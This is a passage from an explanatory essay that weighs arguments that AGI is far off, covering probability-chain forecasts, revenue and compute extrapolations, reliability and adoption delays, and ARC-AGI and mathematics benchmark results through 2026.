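Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any ten probabilities will multiply to a small number. Giving every step 80% yields 11%, and giving every step 90% yields 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that someone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen. In one of his examples, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each about 50%, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one reader answers that two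 examples are not enough to establish a fallacy. Businesses use the same method, with fair success, to estimate how many potential customers will buy something.

Another reader objects that one can only multiply probabilities that are independent. This is not quite right, because the following rule holds however strongly the steps are correlated:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_{10}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_{10} \mid A_1,\dots,A_9)$$

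Each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended. But people tend not to raise their estimates for later steps enough to account for the earlier successes.

Suppose that five technical steps each have a 45% chance of success, close to the average of the first five in the table. If the steps are independent, the probability that all five succeed is 1.8%. Now suppose that they all depend on how fast AI progresses. There is a 30% chance that progress is fast, in which case each step has a 90% chance, and a 70% chance that it is slow, in which case each has about a 26% chance. Each step still has a 45% chance overall, but the probability that all five succeed is now 18%, ten times as high. Each success is evidence that progress is fast, so the probability of the next step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, rises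 from 45% for the first step to 64%, 80%, 87% and 89% for the others.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allowed for this. Their forecast for chip production would have been much lower than 46% if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps. But their technical estimates do not generally rise down the table. The later steps may be harder, or the allowance may be too small.

The steps can also substitute for one another, as when very efficient algorithms make up for expensive chips. The longest critique compares the essay's method to estimating the chance that a sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average, which gives 1/32. The right answer for symmetrical quantities is 1/2, because high values can offset low ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny reasoning this way, and the critic later conceded that they do discuss algorithms much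 more efficient than the brain.

Their 40% estimate for fast learning depends on which routes to it one considers. They worry that AI must learn many jobs by trial and error in the real world, which nobody can speed up. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself Go, could practise quickly because a computer can simulate the board and work out who won. Companies developing self-driving cars had to send them onto real roads, and their systems have taken longer to learn than teenagers do. The critic replies that developers can run 10,000 copies of a system in parallel, and that an AI that first learned to do research could then help automate physical work. Real-world trial and error could long delay an AI that teaches swimming, but it need not delay one that writes software, since that can practise on a computer.

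The last five rows together give a 38% chance that nothing derails progress. One reader points out that all the shocks on the list are bad ones. He adds three lucky ones, such as the opposite of a depression, and gives each a 5% chance of putting the world on track for 2043. By the essay's own estimate, the world is otherwise off track 99% of the time, so the lucky shocks matter much more than the unlucky ones:

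$$0.99 \times 0.14 + 0.01 \times 0.38 \approx 0.14$$

That is more than 30 times the original answer. But a world that is off track may be decades behind, so an economic boom would hardly be enough. If each lucky shock has a 1% chance, the total is about 3%. The same reader objects to the 30% chance that war derails progress. That estimate makes sense while chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, but less so once production has grown massively, as the fifth row assumes. The reply calls this a great criticism and accepts that the estimate may be too high.

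The result also depends on the high bar. If AGI only has to exist, the rows on price, robots and mass production can be dropped, and multiplying the other seven gives 9%. That is probably still too low, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated those seven with the higher bar in mind. Sanders agrees that AGI by 2043 is far more likely than transformative AGI by 2043. His rough guess for transformative AGI by 2053 is 3%, and he and Allyn-Feuer put it at 41% by 2100.

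Most of the delay in this argument comes from missing tools. If we were certain that researchers would find the algorithms, its final probability would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The main evidence against it from 2026 is that AI may soon help with several steps at once. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), a researcher raises an estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Such automation would be a shared cause, like the one in the example above, because it would make better algorithms, faster learning and lower costs all more likely. But the estimate is one person's judgement, and the researcher calls these guesses unstable. It is also weak evidence about how soon factories could produce cheap robots.

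### What it would take to automate all remote work

Ege Erdil also expects a shortage of tools, but his forecast is for a less demanding milestone, the full automation of jobs that people can do from home. In April 2025, he gave this a 50% chance of happening within about 20 years and a 30% chance within ten.

Erdil extrapolates from revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate. He estimates that remote jobs worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year and assumes that AI would be doing all of them once its revenue reached that level. He measures progress by the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips. In early 2025 that was running at about $157 billion a year, seven doublings short of $20 trillion.

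If revenue doubles every year, seven doublings take seven years. Erdil expects growth to slow, because fast growth usually ends. The revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. If the first doubling took one year and the growth rate then fell by about 30% with each doubling, as he expects, all seven would take about 26 years. He also noticed that the company's annual revenue had been rising by a steady $80 billion a year since early 2023. At that pace the seven doublings would take about 250 years, which he considers too pessimistic.

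NVIDIA has since reported $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, equivalent to $385 billion a year. The steady increase would have produced $277 billion a year, yearly doubling $444 billion, and the slowing growth that Erdil expects a little over $400 billion. The steady increase was therefore too pessimistic, but 18 months of data is too little to tell whether the wait is seven years or 26.

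The $20 trillion threshold is a weaker part of the argument. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of what people earn, its revenue would be $2 trillion, and even the slowing trend would reach that in about six years. Erdil's argument therefore depends on AI being expensive when it first becomes able to do the work.

His reason is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easy to make a computer play draughts well but hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move very efficiently. Arithmetic is so recent that people do it badly, and simple machines can beat them. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by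 Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He expects computers' advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the tasks for which evolution best equipped us.

He then assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the brains it replaces:

1. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴.
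2. At the end of 2024, all NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, as much as four million brains.
3. If chips continue to get cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, more than ten times the total for all human brains.

Erdil regards this as a reasonable default date for AI's work to become more economically important than people's. But nobody knows how much computation a brain does. In a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second might be enough to match its performance. At the lowest figure, the chips of 2024 already matched the computing power of 400 million brains.

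AI also does not have to replace every remote worker at first. Even if the leading AI companies had 10,000 researchers, matching their brains would take 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 1/400 of NVIDIA's 2024 total. If AI then made AI research much faster, it could replace the other remote workers sooner than we would predict from any trend in revenue or chip prices.

Erdil thinks this is unlikely because research depends on more than thinking. Researchers also need computing power for experiments and data from the real world, and many of the best ideas only work at a large scale, where experiments cost the most. Sanders makes a similar point about an AI that gives each researcher four times the output. If research is an equal mix of labour and capital, a standard economic formula makes its output proportional to

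$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{capital}}$$

so four times the labour only doubles the output. Much better researchers could waste fewer experiments, however, and the formula has no place for that. Erdil calls his own arguments on this point "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, at some time within ten years, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

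Other figures attributed to Erdil refer to different events. Dwarkesh Patel titled the opening part of an interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, also of Mechanize, "AGI will take another 3 decades". *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) includes him in its chart of changing forecasts but does not mention him among those who changed theirs. Everyone on the chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

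The best evidence for Erdil in 2026 is that AI was still failing in April at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, the kind of work he is forecasting, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026). But MIT FutureTech also cites evidence that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding in a few years. If so, a 95% failure rate is compatible with this work being automated well before 2045.

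### From a demonstration to a dependable product

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot company iRobot, thinks people underestimate how long it takes to make a demonstration reliable. He often uses self-driving cars as an example. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Germany got a van to drive itself along a motorway at about 90 kilometres an hour. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in 2020, when Waymo opened its service in Phoenix. Developers spent most of the 33 years in between on weather, roadworks, odd behaviour by other drivers and other problems that a demonstration can avoid. Even in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and stayed at traffic lights that had gone dark in a San Francisco power cut.

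On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has graded them every New Year since and plans to continue until 2050. He expected driverless taxis in half of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028, and a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048. He predicted that no robot before 2050 would understand people the way a six-year-old does.

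In his scorecard of January 2026, he also predicted that the hands of robots in practical use will remain much clumsier than people's until at least 2036. He had explained in an essay a few months earlier that human hands contain about 17,000 touch sensors, but companies were training humanoid robots mostly on video, which does not record touch. This delay comes from missing tools (sensors and data) and perhaps from not knowing how to use touch.

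Brooks's record on self-driving cars is good and a useful corrective to the companies that promised them by 2020. But most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, so they can be proved too pessimistic only if it happens sooner. He also predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. He later accepted that large language models were that thing and had arrived in 2023. The transformer, which they are based on, was published in 2017, so in this case the missing idea was already in print when he made the prediction.

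Progress in self-driving cars may also be a misleading guide to progress in automating office work. A car must react within a second, and a mistake can kill someone. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, and a person can check the result before anyone uses it. Brooks's argument is strongest for definitions of AGI that include robotics, and for jobs in which mistakes are costly and hard to notice.

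Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, draws a similar lesson from leading the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system. In October 2025, he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He compared the remaining work to a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Extra nines of reliability matter because small errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 37% of such jobs. At 99.9% it will complete 90%, and at 99.99% it will complete 99%. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do much better than this. Reliability may therefore improve faster in programming, where tests expose many mistakes, than in work where mistakes go unnoticed for months.

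Karpathy also listed abilities that agents lacked, including continual learning and reliable use of a computer's screen and keyboard. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable, and he based his estimate of a decade on intuition from long experience in the field rather than a calculation. In his view, most of the remaining work is engineering, though some ideas are still to be found. Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Gary Marcus think that something more basic is missing, although the writer Scott Alexander has replied that even a new paradigm might not take long.

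The interview took place when many people had become sceptical that AGI would arrive soon. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expectations of early AGI spread after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, fell in the second half of 2025 and returned in early 2026, when many experts began to predict that AI would soon accelerate its own development. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that he had still written about 80% of his code himself in November, with some automatic completion, but that agents were writing about 80% of it by December. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming. He did not give a new date for AGI, and he still found that agents made mistakes he had to watch for.

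The change counts against the view that coding agents were many years from being useful. It counts less against his forecast of a decade, since a programmer who checks everything still supplies the last few nines of reliability. Sarma and colleagues propose a clearer test. They argue that the assumptions behind long forecasts will need revision once AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. According to Redwood Research, AI can often do very large software tasks if they need few new ideas and the result is easy to check. So AI may already pass the software test on some projects, but not on those where the hard part is deciding what to build or whether it works.

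### From a product to an economic effect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect another delay after AI works and before it changes the world. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have that effect. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, early use of those products, and the slower adaptation of whole industries. Each stage takes time, and laboratory progress speeds up only some of them.

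Their main historical example is the slow spread of electric motors through factories. Owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and retrained the workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Hospitals in the United States bought a program from the software company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it in 2021, it missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised many false alarms. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to wait for evidence, and even a better algorithm still needs a trial.

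Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which suggests very fast adoption, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. These figures predate agents that could do much.

The comparison with electricity may overstate the delay. Factories had to move their machines to benefit from electric motors, but an AI agent that can use email, documents and ordinary software can work in an office designed for people. If AI could do a whole job, an employer could take it on much like a contractor, and a new company could start with AI workers and compete with firms that were slow to change. Liability laws, licensing rules and customers' preference for people would still cause delays, especially in medicine and law.

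Karpathy switched to agents within a few weeks, which shows how quickly people can adopt a tool that works. His switch is at most weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because they expect faster adoption where mistakes do little harm and individuals can decide for themselves. A hospital or bank that changed as quickly would be much stronger evidence against it.

Their argument bears on when AGI will arrive only if the definition of AGI includes widespread use, because the delays they document occur mostly after somebody has built a capable system. They do doubt that AI will soon outdo people at everything, and they think AGI is a poor milestone because no single capability would bring sudden economic effects.

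## Tests of the abilities that current systems are said to lack

Many forecasts that artificial general intelligence is far off depend on a claim that current systems lack some ability and will not gain it from more training of the same kind. Such a claim is easier to check than a predicted date. Researchers can devise a test that requires the ability, confirm that ordinary people pass it, and give it to each new model. But the results go out of date quickly. On one such test, the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in December.

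### Learning new abstractions

François Chollet, who created a popular neural network library, argued in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill by adding training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns skills that its developers did not prepare it for. In his view, language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from their training, so they should fail even easy tasks if the tasks are new enough. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years.

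With the paper, Chollet published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 (the letters ARC stand for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This example uses the same rule as a puzzle in the public collection, on smaller grids:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Your turn

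■□     ■□□□        ■■     ■■■■        □■
□■  →  □■□□        □■  →  □■□■        ■■  →  ?
       □□■□               □□■■
       □□□■               □□□■
```

The rule is to replace each filled square with a copy of the whole input, and each empty square with a blank of the same size. The rows of the answer are therefore □□□■, □□■■, □■□■ and ■■■■. A solver needs no vocabulary or factual knowledge. Memorising the answers to other puzzles does not help, because every puzzle has its own rule.

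The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, calls its tests 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that a typical person can solve them all. In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues found that people solved 64% of one public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on average.

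Chollet was right about the models he was criticising. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in their size and training data. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". His argument therefore counts against the claim that scaling up pretraining is enough, but much less against current methods as a whole, which include reasoning.

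ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small computer games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a handful of possible moves, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which a player discovers only by walking around and sometimes losing. The score for each level depends on how many moves the AI needs:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

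Here *a* is the number of moves the AI made, and *h* is the number that a fairly good human player needed on a first attempt. If the human needed 10 moves and the AI 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needed 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The formula penalises a program that finds the solution by trying everything.

The table gives the best results from 2025 to late 2026. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the foundation's standard setup.

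| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

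The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same score for ARC-AGI-2. The winning systems are weaker evidence of general ability than the table suggests, because their developers built them for these puzzles. But they show that people can now solve Chollet's puzzles with freely available models and no internet connection.

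### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received very different scores on the same private set of ARC-AGI-3 games under two setups, or harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harnesses differed in what the model could remember between moves. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's private reasoning, and the software condensed the record when it grew too long.

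Working in the standard harness is like solving a maze while forgetting one's thoughts after every step, with only notes to go on. Reasoning more at each step was a poor substitute for remembering the earlier ones. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness it reached 62.7% only at the maximum setting, and that run cost $26,000, compared with $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9%.

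OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

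According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings like these, which every customer can use, but objects to software that contains knowledge about the test. The higher score is probably the better guide to what a customer could do with Astra, while the lower one is better for comparing models. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win using only its own notes.

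Mixing the two scores exaggerates the speed of progress. Under standard conditions, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra, but many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects launch coverage that made this comparison. The gap between harnesses remained in December, when Faisal reported that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 70.3% with one and 100% with the other.

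ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more moves than people, even in games it could win. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of its 55 games, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game completed. Chollet defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so how Astra compares with people depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or dollars.

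Because the games were private, Astra could not have memorised the solutions, but it could have trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence of such training on the older puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in an ARC grid, although the testers had not told it the code or mentioned ARC. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones to limit the benefit of such training. Outsiders cannot check how much Astra had trained on similar games before September.

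Winning these games, even without any such practice, would not make a system an AGI. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### World models and planning

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions. For example, a person moving a sofa can imagine turning it before lifting it. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of the knowledge this requires. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the eyes, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is suggestive, but much of what a child sees is repetitive, and people born blind become intelligent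 without any visual data.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. An encoder *E* turns a picture into a list of numbers that describes the scene. A predictor *P* estimates how those numbers will change after a series of actions. To reach a goal, the system chooses the actions that minimise

$$\left\lVert P\big(E(x),\,a_1,\ldots,a_T\big) - E(g)\right\rVert$$

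where *x* is a picture of the present scene, *g* is a picture of the goal and the *a*'s are the actions. The double bars measure how far the predicted scene is from the goal. Because the system predicts a description of the scene and not every pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Training has to prevent one form of cheating: if the encoder gave every picture the same description, all the predictions would be correct and useless.

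In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The robot picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar laboratory 65% to 80% of the time, but people had to give it pictures of the intermediate steps. This is good evidence that the approach can work for simple movements, but it does not show that language models cannot acquire a world model another way.

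Astra's games are evidence that they can. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its plans. In a different setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes in the maze game, then added others to fight guards and predict patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. The result does what LeCun says a world model is for, although it consists partly of readable code.

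But a maze on a grid is much simpler than a kitchen. In ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves until the player does, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Cloth, liquids and other people are harder to predict, so success in these games would not show that a robot can fold a shirt. LeCun's objection, like Brooks's, is therefore strongest for definitions of AGI that include physical work.

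He also argues that language models must fail at long tasks because they produce one word at a time, and each word adds a small risk of error. Karpathy's extra nines of reliability matter so much because these risks compound. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, is a counterexample with about 17 million lines. If every line had an independent one-in-a-million risk of error and no errors could be corrected, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. That calculation does not apply to a system that can check its work, because it can also correct the errors it finds.

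### Reliable generalisation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training examples but unreliably to others. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it copied the other digits but still wrote 0 at the end. The training examples fit both "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0", but a person would almost certainly have chosen the first rule.

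Marcus thinks AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, which apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar cases. If he is right, current systems may still solve some new problems, but their successes are a poor guide to where they will fail next. This matters a great deal to an employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised.

In 2025, he cited as support a test in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length without changing the method. The models did well with a few discs and failed almost completely with ten, even when the researchers supplied the method.

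Critics replied that ten discs require 1,023 moves, which most people could not write out without a mistake either, and that a model could solve the puzzle by writing a short program. Some versions of another puzzle in the study had no solution. The experiment shows that those models were bad at following a simple procedure for a long time, but it is less clear that they failed to understand it. The models are also now more than a year old.

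A controlled test from early 2026 separates familiar from unfamiliar cases more clearly. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build software to help a model play three of the foundation's public games, then tried the software on other games they had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the software. Most of the 97.1% therefore reflected the researchers' knowledge of the games, so that score alone would badly overstate the model's ability.

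Astra later won nearly all the private games without this kind of help. This is strong evidence against the view that systems built on neural networks cannot cope with new rules. It is weaker evidence that such systems are reliable, because the test covers only one kind of problem, and players can tell they have made progress when they reach the next level.

*ARC-AGI-3* proposes a narrower limit: reasoning models can automate work if they already know a lot about the subject and there is an exact way to check their answers. Programming and mathematics often allow such a check, but writing a good business plan doesn't. This would help explain why AI did so well on difficult mathematics in 2026 while still failing at most freelance projects in April.

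Marcus's remedy is also closer to current practice than it once was. Developers routinely connect models to programming languages and proof checkers, which follow explicit rules. If such combinations lead to AGI, he will have been right that neural networks needed symbols, but that need would not be a reason to expect AGI to take a long time.

### Continual learning and learning from few examples

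Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that the main obstacle to using AI like an employee is its lack of continual learning. He compares working with current models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After a mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next. He argues that no instructions would be good enough, because a player improves by practising and hearing the result. Hassabis also considers continual learning unsolved.

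Part of the problem is that new training can destroy old knowledge. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. While it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly forgot the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, but doing this separately for every customer would be expensive, and they would need to recheck each changed model for safety.

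Developers therefore usually rely on a long context (the text a model can read at once) and on files where the model keeps notes. In the two ARC-AGI-3 experiments, Sol's score nearly tripled and Astra's rose by more than half without any change to their parameters, because the software preserved more of what they had already worked out. Some of their apparent inability to learn was therefore due to a lack of memory, which engineers could fix with two settings.

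Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors went further, winning first place for the best paper in the 2026 ARC Prize with a system that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did and lets the model search it with code. But even a perfect record would not fully answer Patel. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, while his examples concern skills that an employee builds up over months. The score also does not measure whether anything learned in one game helps in the next. And the judgement an editor gains from working on hundreds of reports is harder to write down in a memory file than the fact that a client dislikes long ones.

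Some systems change their parameters during a test, a method called test-time training. For an ARC puzzle, they rotate or recolour the few examples to make more, train briefly on these and then answer. This method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. But the system normally discards the changes before the next puzzle, so it does not retain what it learned.

Whether current systems can learn from few examples depends on whether their initial training counts. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while a leading language model trains on more than 10 trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. After that training, however, the model can learn a new task from very few examples. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated a version of this in 2016 with a network that could recognise a new kind of object from a single labelled picture, because it had already trained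 on thousands of similar problems.

Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but only after training on vastly more text than any person could read. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 without first training on internet text. A model evidently does not need to be huge to learn to solve one kind of puzzle, but nobody has shown that one this small could learn a profession.

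### Original insight

A system could pass all these tests and still never have an idea new to humanity. Deutsch and Goertzel both doubt that current AI can have such an idea. Mathematics is the easiest field in which to check, because a proof is either valid or not.

FrontierMath tests models on unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each problem has a known answer, such as a large number, that a program can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains problems that could take a specialist weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. OpenAI paid for much of the collection and had access to many of the problems, though Epoch AI withheld some. Even if this access had no effect, the score measures skill at problems that someone has already solved.

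Open problems are a better test of originality, since nobody can have put the solution in the training data. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a small fixed number. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a companion paper.

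The claims that followed were larger and relied more on software for checking. In September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found a case in which they do not. In that case, a smoothly flowing fluid, pushed by a smooth outside force, reaches a point at which the equations break down. The official problem allows such a force, but the result does not settle whether the same can happen without one.

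OpenAI published a paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company will not claim the prize. There is a dispute over how much the system relied on people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started working on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denies this.

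Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* with a real part above 1 is

$$\zeta(s)=\frac{1}{1^s}+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate.

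Only three months earlier, after Claude had made progress on a related question, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* stated that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read in full. A day after its release, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

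A computer can accept a proof and still mislead its readers in several ways. The checkers dealt with each of them:

- The code might prove an easier statement than the one advertised. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib.
- The proof might contain a hidden assumption. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that its five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
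- Lean itself might have a bug. Several other checkers also accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written Lean's core in different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.
- The files might contain code designed to fool the checker. The reviewers therefore ran their checks on an exported copy that could not execute anything.

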